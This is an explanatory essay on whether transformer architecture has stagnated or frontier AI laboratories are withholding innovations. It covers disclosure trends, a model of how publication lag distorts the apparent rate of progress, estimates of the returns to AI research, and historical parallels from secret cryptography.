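# Reduced publication by frontier AI laboratories and the apparent stagnation of language-model architecture

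## The claim that language-model architecture has stalled

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them are based on the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Several observers argue that this design has changed little since then and that most of the later progress had other sources. Over much of the same period, the frontier laboratories, companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, have published less and less about how they build those models. Outsiders may therefore see few new architectural ideas either because researchers have found few or because the companies have not disclosed the ones they found.

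A model's architecture is the fixed design of its network, which specifies the layers, how they connect and what each one computes. It does not include training data, training method or size. Two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in what they can do because one learned from more or better text. Architecture is also distinct from training efficiency, which is how much computation a developer needs to reach a given performance, and from general capability, which is what the finished model can do. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

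### One token's path through a transformer

When a language model is given the words "The river burst its" to continue, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a lookup table that replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. In gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, the vocabulary has about 201,000 entries and each vector has 2,880 numbers. The blogger Malte Skarupke calculates in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (January 2026) that the table alone therefore holds about 580 million numbers.

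The vector for "its" then enters an attention layer, where it picks up information from the other tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It scores every token so far by taking the dot product of that token's key with the query of "its", converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values according to those weights. The output is the sum of wⱼvⱼ over all tokens j so far, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d) and d is the length of a key vector. If "river" and "burst" receive large weights, the vector for "its" now carries information about a flood.

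A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies again. These layers hold a large share of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, and small normalization layers keep the numbers in a range where training stays stable. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer make up one block, and the model stacks many blocks. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in December 2024, has 61 (Sebastian Raschka, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, 2025). After the final block, an output layer turns the last vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which should be high for "banks". The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

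A few more terms recur in the debate. A mixture of experts is a transformer with many parallel feed-forward blocks ("experts") in place of one, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average error in that prediction, so lower is better. A compute-efficiency gain, which laboratories also call a compute multiplier, is the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed to reach a given level of performance.

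Anyone can download the weights, or trained parameters, of an open-weight model and inspect its architecture directly. The company behind a closed model sells access to it as a service and withholds the weights, and usually the design.

### What the holders of the claim say

Skarupke bases his version of the claim on source code. He writes that a modern open model is still a stack of attention blocks, matrix multiplications and normalization layers, much like the 2017 transformer, but that "almost everything has changed in the details." In gpt-oss, layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to a short window. DeepSeek encodes a token's position in only part of its query and key vectors. Mixture-of-experts models differ in how many experts they have, how the router chooses among them and what fraction runs at once, from about 3% in Kimi K2 to 25% in Grok. He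 judged that larger departures, such as Mamba 2 and linear attention (substitutes for standard attention that need less computation), had not really entered use by January 2026.

Skarupke makes this claim without complaint. He used to think that fixing language models' odd failures would take algorithmic breakthroughs. He now thinks that many small steps in many directions will be enough, though he would be surprised to see no big steps at all.

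Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with open models from 2024 and 2025 and lists a similar set of changes. The recent models encode position by rotating vectors, share one set of keys and values among several attention heads to save memory, and use a newer activation function. He asks whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". His question is about open models, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described closed ones in similar terms, writing in 2025 of tweaks to "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use".

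In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the transformer itself made a huge difference, as did running it with well-chosen settings. He estimates that other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together made training perhaps ten times more efficient, a gain of about 30% a year. He reached this figure by multiplying three rough estimates: two- to threefold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for a group of five familiar refinements, and another twofold for further tricks that the experiments he relied on had left out. He had estimated a three- to fivefold gain in an earlier version of the essay, but raised the figure after readers objected. Byrnes says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

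Much of his evidence comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most improvements, the increase was less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over a network of the type that preceded the transformer, but the combined changes delivered only 7.9-fold. When the team extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the move to the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and quantity of training text accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 2022 correction was not a change to the architecture.

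Byrnes's tenfold figure covers a category that only partly overlaps with architecture. It includes optimizers (the procedures that adjust parameters during training) and tokenizers, which are not part of the architecture, and omits some changes that are. Sharing keys and values, and DeepSeek's method of compressing them, change what an attention layer computes, but Byrnes classes them as techniques that make long texts practical to process, a category he considers very important but could not quantify. The figure therefore supports the claim that core algorithms improved slowly, but it is weaker evidence of how many worthwhile changes to the transformer researchers have found.

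### Why a slowdown in ideas would matter

One explanation for a slowdown is "fishing out", the hypothesis that researchers find the easy ideas in a field first, so later ones take more effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term for the decline in research productivity as technology advances. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from their web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

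The returns parameter, r, measures how far this effect holds progress back. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so r is 2 if efficiency quadruples. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes r from a standard model in growth economics, in which efficiency A grows at the rate θ × E^λ × A^(−β). Here E is current research effort, θ is a constant, λ sets how much faster progress goes when effort rises, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A increases. In this model r = λ/β, so fishing out lowers r by raising β.

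An r of 1 is a threshold in forecasts of what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains it with a toy example in which the number of chips is fixed. One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. In this case r is below 1. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks. As long as the number of papers needed keeps rising that slowly, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, and r is above 1.

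Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI found about 0.83 for computer chess, its best-documented case. Tadepalli's central estimate for AI is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He calculates r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Based on staff numbers at the laboratories, he estimates that research input grows roughly 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency must grow as fast to hold r at 1. A gain of 30% a year from core algorithms falls far short, so any case for a high r must depend on better data, better engineering, or algorithms that outsiders have not counted. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs, more than all his other inputs combined.

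### Three readings of a quiet record

The stagnation claim rests on what people outside the laboratories can see. Skarupke and Raschka examined released models. Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known techniques from before mid-2023 and say they did not test "less widely known" innovations. The companies with the most researchers and computing power tend to disclose the least. Skarupke remarks that little has been published on how models compress a long conversation in order to continue it. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only aggregate shares, so Tadepalli could not use the detail in his estimates.

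The published record may contain few new architectures because researchers found few. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with this, since they suggest long periods of refinement separated by rare, large transitions. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suspects that very large efficiency innovations are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. His inference is only as reliable as his knowledge of what the laboratories have found. If it is correct, fishing out is well advanced and r is probably low, at least for architecture.

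Laboratories may also have found ideas and withheld them. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10, and he guessed that the total gain had reached fourfold a year. Byrnes finds this implausible because a fourfold annual gain would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double counting. When a company buys more chips, they may spend more time idle, and engineers who restore the old utilization could record their work as an algorithmic gain, even though the only lasting change is more hardware. His suspicion is reasonable, but he cannot check it, and he admits that he feels odd correcting someone who knows far more about training language models. If undisclosed gains are as large as Amodei describes, the true r is higher than the public record implies.

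The remaining possibility is that effort moved from architecture to data, systems engineering and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what forecasters label algorithmic progress is really better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared public model recipes from GPT-2 onwards with public datasets from roughly the same years and found that the datasets contributed more, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Skarupke noticed the shift in the reports on OLMo, a series of fully documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. The second report discusses architecture, optimization and data, while the third is almost all about data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,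 has described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling between two ages of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If so, a period of little architectural change reveals little about r, which measures software progress of every kind.

These readings can all be partly true, and it can be hard to tell which of them explains even a single well-documented gap. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of their compute. The commenter found no method in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained the lead. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained on about twenty times as much book text, which might explain it. He added that an undisclosed technique or simply better tuning might also be the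 reason.

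## What laboratories stopped publishing after 2020

The commenter who puzzled over Gopher could search DeepMind's paper for clues. Frontier laboratories have since disclosed less, though they cut back at different times and on different subjects. The change is clearest in OpenAI's own documents, which described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but GPT-4 hardly at all in 2023.

### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

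*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct most of its design. The paper reported that the model has 96 layers, represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers, and runs 96 copies of the attention calculation, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer. It also stated that the feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the token vectors.

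These figures are consistent with one another. If the token vector has length d, the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer hold 4d² parameters, and the two matrices of a feed-forward layer hold 8d². Each block therefore holds 12d² parameters, and 96 blocks hold about 174 billion, close to the 175 billion that OpenAI announced. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes four more operations per parameter, so training takes six in all. Over 300 billion training tokens, the total is 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the figure Brown and colleagues printed in an appendix.

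The GPT-3 paper still had gaps. It described two of its five data sources only as "internet-based books corpora". According to the paper, GPT-3 kept GPT-2's architecture except that layers attending to the whole text alternated with layers attending mostly to nearby tokens. The paper covered this change in a single clause and a reference to earlier work, but that was enough to show readers how little OpenAI had changed the architecture between 2019 and 2020, so they could attribute most of GPT-3's improvement to size and data.

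OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a "Transformer-style" network trained first to predict the next token and then on human feedback. OpenAI said it would give no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

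| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Transformer, as in GPT-2 | "Transformer-style" |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers, vector length, heads | 96; 12,288; 96 | Withheld |
| Attention pattern | Full and banded layers alternate | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
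| Training data | Five sources, with size and share of each | Public and licensed data |
| Training method | Optimizer, learning rate, batch size | Next-token prediction, then human feedback |

OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding details about GPT-4 would apply whether or not the model contained a new architectural idea, so the secrecy doesn't show whether it did. Even if the model were entirely conventional, a competitor could use its parameter count and training compute to estimate its cost and plan a rival.

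OpenAI did announce one technical achievement: infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably as models grow. Its engineers trained small models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to their losses (C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants), and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately soon after the run began. The published plot sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows how well the curve fits but not how much compute any of the models used. The announcement is evidence that OpenAI had found useful training methods and kept them to itself, but it is not evidence about the architecture.

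Outsiders tried to estimate GPT-4's size from that plot. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combines it with 2020 formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data, and arrives at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. The same paper suggests that a base model of about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens is more realistic if GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. The estimated number of parameters therefore varied about fifteenfold depending on one unknown fact about the architecture. More specific figures later came from leaks rather than from OpenAI.

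### What the companies say about newer models

OpenAI described its models after GPT-4 in what *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls a "more fragmented mixture" of system cards, launch posts and model pages. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks, test results and safeguards. OpenAI had already attached a long one to the GPT-4 report. Such documents can describe a model's behavior at length while revealing almost nothing about how its layers work, so how much a company publishes is a poor guide to how open it is about architecture.

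Google discloses slightly more. It has said that its Gemini models are mixtures of experts, but this leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes one such model from another, such as the router and the share of experts that run at once. Amodei's remark about "tweaks" to the basic transformer is even vaguer about Anthropic's Claude, since the word could cover anything from a new activation function to a new attention mechanism.

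Google researchers also continue to publish papers on new architectures, usually without stating whether any product uses them. Google may already use some of these designs in Gemini and may have tried and dropped others, so the papers alone are not a reliable measure of progress at the frontier.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication, according to details of the report reproduced in Slashdot's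 *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

These interviews with current and former staff do not establish how many papers DeepMind has delayed or stopped. An embargo would only delay disclosure, lengthening the publication lag, which is the time between a laboratory's first use of an idea and its public disclosure. If a six-month embargo were DeepMind's only restriction, outsiders in October 2026 would be missing only the sensitive work that became ready for publication after April. If colleagues refuse approval, however, the paper may never appear, and outsiders cannot tell that it is missing.

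Fortune (2026) links the rules to departures from DeepMind. According to data from Zeki, 25% of the people who left in the preceding twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for research-minded staff. Their evidence is that the two changes coincided, which only weakly supports a causal claim, especially as rivals were recruiting hard at the time. People who change employers also take their knowledge with them, so a technique could become common across the frontier laboratories without being published.

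### Meta's closure and partial reopening

For several years Meta was the exception among large American laboratories because it released the weights of its Llama models. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, and Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta would not make the model's design and code public. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the details Meta did not disclose.

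Meta nevertheless wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, with improvements to model architecture, optimization and data curation. To measure the gain, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results and compared how much training compute the old and new methods needed to reach the same performance. The new method needed less than a tenth of the compute required by Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model.

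This is among the most direct public evidence of undisclosed architectural work, but it is hard to interpret because Meta did not say how much of the gain came from each of the three sources. The claim is consistent with the view that architecture has stalled if nearly all the gain came from better data, but it is strong evidence against that view if a large share came from architecture. Meta also measured the gain against its own previous model, so it may have been catching up with methods that its rivals already used. Meta added that Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", but rivals' closed base models are not normally available to other companies.

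Meta ended this closure on 15 October 2026, when it released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta had already released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta's flagship design therefore stayed hidden for about six months, as long as DeepMind's embargo.

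Anyone can now inspect the architecture of version 1.2, but the weights alone do not show which changes produced the tenfold gain Meta claimed in April. The April model may also have had a different design. It accepted up to 262,000 tokens of input, while the October release has a context window of a million, so Meta changed something between the two.

The field did not close at a single moment. OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023 and then released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. Meta was still publishing the weights of its best models when reports of DeepMind's new rules appeared. Treating 2023 as the dividing line between open and closed would misdate the change for at least two of the four companies.

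### Two attempts to measure transparency

Since 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has graded large AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The indicators cover subjects such as training data, computing resources, capabilities, risk assessment and model distribution. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Trendflows, a website that summarizes the results, reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

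The test changed between the two editions, so the fall of 18 points may not mean that companies became more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, introduced new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. It also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). A company that disclosed as much as in 2024 could have lost points. The earlier rise was uneven: the eight developers that took part in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, but AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained one. Companies away from the frontier can change the average substantially while the scores of the laboratories that matter most to the stagnation debate stay the same.

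Even a perfectly consistent index of this kind would not measure how much innovation is hidden. Most of its indicators have nothing to do with architecture. DeepSeek's architectures are public, yet the company loses points if it does not disclose where its training text came from. A company that uses a standard transformer can also score low, because it loses the same number of points for withholding details whether or not they contain anything new. The index also gives no extra weight to valuable secrets. Withholding an idea that halves the cost of training might lower a company's score by a single point, or not at all if no indicator covers it.

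The second measure comes from an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Companies now produce over 90% of the survey's notable models, so universities can do little to fill the gap with their own. According to Analytics Drift's summary of the survey, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing dataset sizes and training duration for their latest models. The summary also lists the Transparency Index's drop from 58 to 40 among the survey's findings, so the two Stanford measures are not independent.

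The count of 80 models overstates how much architectural information is undisclosed, because developers of open-weight models often withhold training code (the software that runs the training process) even though their architectures are public. The missing parameter counts are more relevant, since without them outsiders cannot begin the kind of reconstruction that GPT-3's published dimensions allowed. The link between capability and secrecy is a bigger problem for the stagnation claim than either figure. A laboratory with a better architecture would probably have one of the more capable models, and laboratories disclose the least about those.

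## How withheld results distort the apparent rate of innovation

A field can look as if it is slowing down when its laboratories grow more secretive, as several have since 2020. If laboratories had instead always published one idea in ten, outsiders would count too few ideas every year, but their count would still rise and fall with the true number. How much growing secrecy distorts the trend depends on the publication lag and the disclosure share, which is the fraction of a period's innovations that ever become public.

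### Disclosure share and publication lag

Suppose that laboratories find ten architectural innovations a year for seven years, while the share they publish falls by ten percentage points a year, from 90% to 30%. Outsiders would count nine innovations in the first year and three in the last, and would conclude that discovery had slowed by two-thirds, although its rate had not changed. Their count is the number of innovations found multiplied by the share published, so they cannot tell from the count alone which of the two has fallen. If the share then stays at 30%, the count stays at three and the apparent decline stops, even though laboratories are no more open than before.

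Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight, but laboratories have the most reason to withhold the valuable ones. Suppose one of the year's ten ideas doubles training efficiency and the other nine raise it by 5% each. Together, all ten multiply efficiency by about 3.1. If a laboratory publishes the nine small ideas and withholds the large one, its disclosure share is 90%, but the published ideas multiply efficiency by about 1.55.

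A constant publication lag makes outsiders underestimate current efficiency, but it doesn't distort the growth rate they see while growth is steady. Suppose efficiency triples every year and laboratories always publish their results a year late. Outsiders then see a third of the true level at any date, but they still see it triple each year. They would learn of any real slowdown a year late.

A growing publication lag also makes the growth rate look lower than it is. Suppose efficiency still triples every year, but over four years the lag grows steadily from zero to two years. By the end, laboratories have improved efficiency 81-fold, while outsiders see the methods of two years earlier and measure a ninefold gain, or about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

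| Year | Lag in years | True efficiency | Visible efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 27 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 243 | 243 |

On a logarithmic scale, the visible growth rate equals the true rate multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the number of years by which the lag lengthens each year. Here g is one half, so outsiders see half the true growth rate, and an estimate of r based on it would be half the correct value. If laboratories stopped publishing altogether, g would be 1 from then on and outsiders would see no progress, however fast the laboratories were advancing.

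In the fifth year of the invented example, the laboratories publish everything. Visible efficiency rises 27-fold that year, while true efficiency only triples. Someone who took the public figures at face value would wrongly report a long slowdown followed by a breakthrough. A closed company can cause a similar but smaller jump by releasing an open-weight model, because outsiders see all at once the changes its engineers made over months or years.

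### Why published ideas can overstate progress

Outsiders can also overestimate the rate of innovation, because many published improvements to the transformer do not help when someone else tries them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed modifications in a single codebase at Google. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings, keeping either the number of parameters or the number of operations close to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline transformer where they could. They then measured each variant's log-perplexity on unseen text and its performance on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German.

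Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The baseline finished with a log-perplexity of 1.838. A gated activation function called SwiGLU lowered this to 1.789 without extra computation, and a simpler form of normalization, RMS norm, lowered it to 1.821 while speeding up training by about 5%. A mixture of experts reached 1.785 with nearly three times as many parameters but almost the same number of operations. The Universal Transformer, which runs one block repeatedly in place of a stack of different blocks, reached only 2.053, much worse than the baseline, despite using nearly four times the computation. The team tried 25 other configurations, and none matched the baseline.

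Most of the changes that did help were small, added parameters, slowed the model down, or had been developed in the codebase that the Google team used for its tests. Narang and colleagues inferred that many reported gains depend on details of implementation. They had contacted the creators of 12 techniques to check for mistakes in the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that these were correct. The team deliberately kept the training settings fixed, which handicaps ideas that need their own tuning, but argued that a truly useful improvement should not be so sensitive. This seems reasonable for a replacement part such as an activation function, but less so for a design that differs greatly from the model for which the settings were chosen.

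Five years later, researchers at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) compared 19 modifications with a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters on twelve standard tests. Six scored higher than random variation would explain, six scored lower, and seven were indistinguishable from the baseline. After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained significant, and one of those repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

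At the larger size of 3 billion parameters, however, all seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The team trained only one baseline at that size, so an unlucky baseline run could account for some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some modifications may help only in much larger models, which frontier laboratories can test far more easily than outsiders.

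The baseline in the 2026 experiments already included SwiGLU and RMS norm, two of the successes of 2021. Researchers proposed dozens of modifications in those years, but few entered common use. Counting papers therefore exaggerates the number of useful ideas. But if the same fraction of papers fails to transfer every year, the count still follows the trend in useful ideas.

Secrecy also hides failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests 100 ideas in 2021 and 300 in 2026, and finds ten useful ones each year. Outsiders who learned of all twenty successes but none of the failures would think research was as productive as ever. Only the laboratory would know that each success now takes three times as many experiments, which is what fishing out predicts. Complete disclosure could therefore strengthen the case for stagnation, even if it revealed ideas unknown to outsiders.

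Companies also gain from hinting at what they withhold. A reputation for secret methods can help them raise money and recruit researchers, while vague claims are hard to disprove and give rivals little to copy. Amodei's account of compute multipliers and Meta's reported tenfold gain may both be accurate, but they warrant some skepticism because neither company has published enough for others to test them.

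### Secrecy as a brake on research

In the model so far, laboratories make the same discoveries whether or not they publish. In practice secrecy may reduce the number of discoveries, since researchers build on one another's work. Suppose three laboratories find three ideas each, all nine ideas are different, and each raises efficiency by 10%. If the laboratories share their ideas, each can use all nine and becomes about 2.4 times as efficient, compared with about 1.3 times if they keep them secret. Without sharing, they may also spend the following year rediscovering one another's ideas.

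If secrecy prevented later inventions, innovation would actually slow, whereas a fall in the share of results that laboratories disclose only makes it look slower. Access to every laboratory's files would let an outsider correct their count of existing inventions, but it would not recover those that nobody made because an earlier one stayed secret.

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered applicants to keep the inventions in more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted the orders en masse when the war ended. This created something close to an experiment on the effects of withholding results. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the affected firms shifted their patenting away from the technologies concerned, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. In a summary of the work, Gross also reports that inventions kept secret for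 a long time received fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that fewer people built on them.

The first of these results may not carry over to AI. Secrecy orders barred those firms from selling their inventions, so they had good reason to work on something else. An AI laboratory chooses what to withhold and can use it in a product immediately. Secrecy may even encourage it to invest in research, because rivals cannot copy the results as easily. The finding about later citations is more relevant, since people cannot build on work they have never seen, whoever withheld it. Universities and small companies probably lose most, because frontier laboratories recover some of one another's ideas by hiring one another's staff.

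### Two secret discoveries in cryptography

It is hard to establish how long an AI laboratory can stay ahead of the public literature, but there are dated records of two similar cases in cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes how he and two colleagues at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography before anyone published it.

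Ellis proved in an internal report of January 1970 that such a system was possible, but his number theory was weak, so he left the search for a practical version to others. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, essentially the algorithm now called RSA. Malcolm Williamson proposed another in January 1974 and later simplified it into a method equivalent to Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

The second case concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team already knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines the same key bits with both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. Some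 differences then appear in the results more often than others, and the attacker can use these patterns to find the key. The team chose the internal tables of DES to resist this attack. It published the whole algorithm but, after discussions with the US National Security Agency, withheld the reasons for its design.

| Discovery | Secret work | Public rediscovery | Disclosure of the secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
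| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Report of August 1976, from an earlier idea | November 1976 | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | About 1992, with details in 1994 |

GCHQ kept Cocks's algorithm secret for 24 years, but the public went without it for less than three and a half years because academics discovered it independently. The lag in the model therefore ends with disclosure or rediscovery, whichever comes first. GCHQ's announcement in 1997 did not look like a burst of progress because the algorithm was already public, and the news mostly changed who deserved credit for it.

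Several public-key methods were published within a year and a half in 1976 and 1977. This made innovation look faster than it was, since GCHQ had found the first methods years before. But some of the published work was new even to the closed community. Ellis writes that nobody there had anticipated the knapsack scheme, which Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman presented in October 1977.

GCHQ also seems to have done less with its discovery than the academics did with theirs. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that it had the mathematics without understanding its significance. A military chain of command can distribute keys to its own units, so the agency's cryptographers had little reason to think about strangers who need to exchange messages. Schneier writes that they did not think of digital signatures. In December 1977, almost eight years after his first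 report, Ellis wrote that colleagues feared impostors might make the method unusable, according to a document quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange. These limits are consistent with secrecy slowing research as well as hiding it, but the agency's narrower needs would also explain them.

Outside evidence supports GCHQ's claim to priority. The surviving copies of its reports are retyped, but papers released by the NSA confirm the order of events, according to the same discussion on Cryptography Stack Exchange. Whitfield Diffie, who published the idea with Hellman, accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. An AI company that hints at secret breakthroughs but provides no dated documents offers much weaker evidence.

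DES resembles an open-weight model in that anyone could inspect the design but not what its designers had learned. IBM's silence about its reasons concealed a strength, though many people took it as a sign of weakness. Outsiders learned more by studying the algorithm carefully. They worked out several of the design criteria, and Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker. When they asked Coppersmith whether his team had known of a stronger attack, he refused to answer, so even after the disclosure outsiders did not know how much IBM was still withholding.

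These cases show that a closed group can stay years ahead of the public, but they are little evidence of how often that happens, because people write histories of secret discoveries that came to light and seldom of secret laboratories that found nothing. The lead should be shorter in AI because researchers move between companies, rivals work on the same problems, and customers can query the finished models. On the other hand, an architecture whose advantages appear only at the largest scale is much harder for a university to rediscover than an idea like Ellis's proof. Ellis thought of the proof in bed one night and finished it in minutes, and academics could rediscover such ideas with little equipment.

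### Corporate publishing after 1980

A company may also publish less because it is doing less science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, matched about 450,000 scientific articles, along with patent records, to more than 4,000 listed American companies for 1980 to 2006. The average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. At IBM, articles fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, and patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

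Arora and colleagues used the prices of company takeovers to test whether this reflected a falling disclosure share, in which companies kept inventing but stopped telling other scientists what they had learned. If buyers still valued science and had only lost interest in publishing it, they should have kept paying more for companies with strong publication records. In the first half of the sample, a publication record 10% larger went with a price about 1.7% higher. In the second half, this premium disappeared while patents kept their value, which suggests that buyers had come to value science less.

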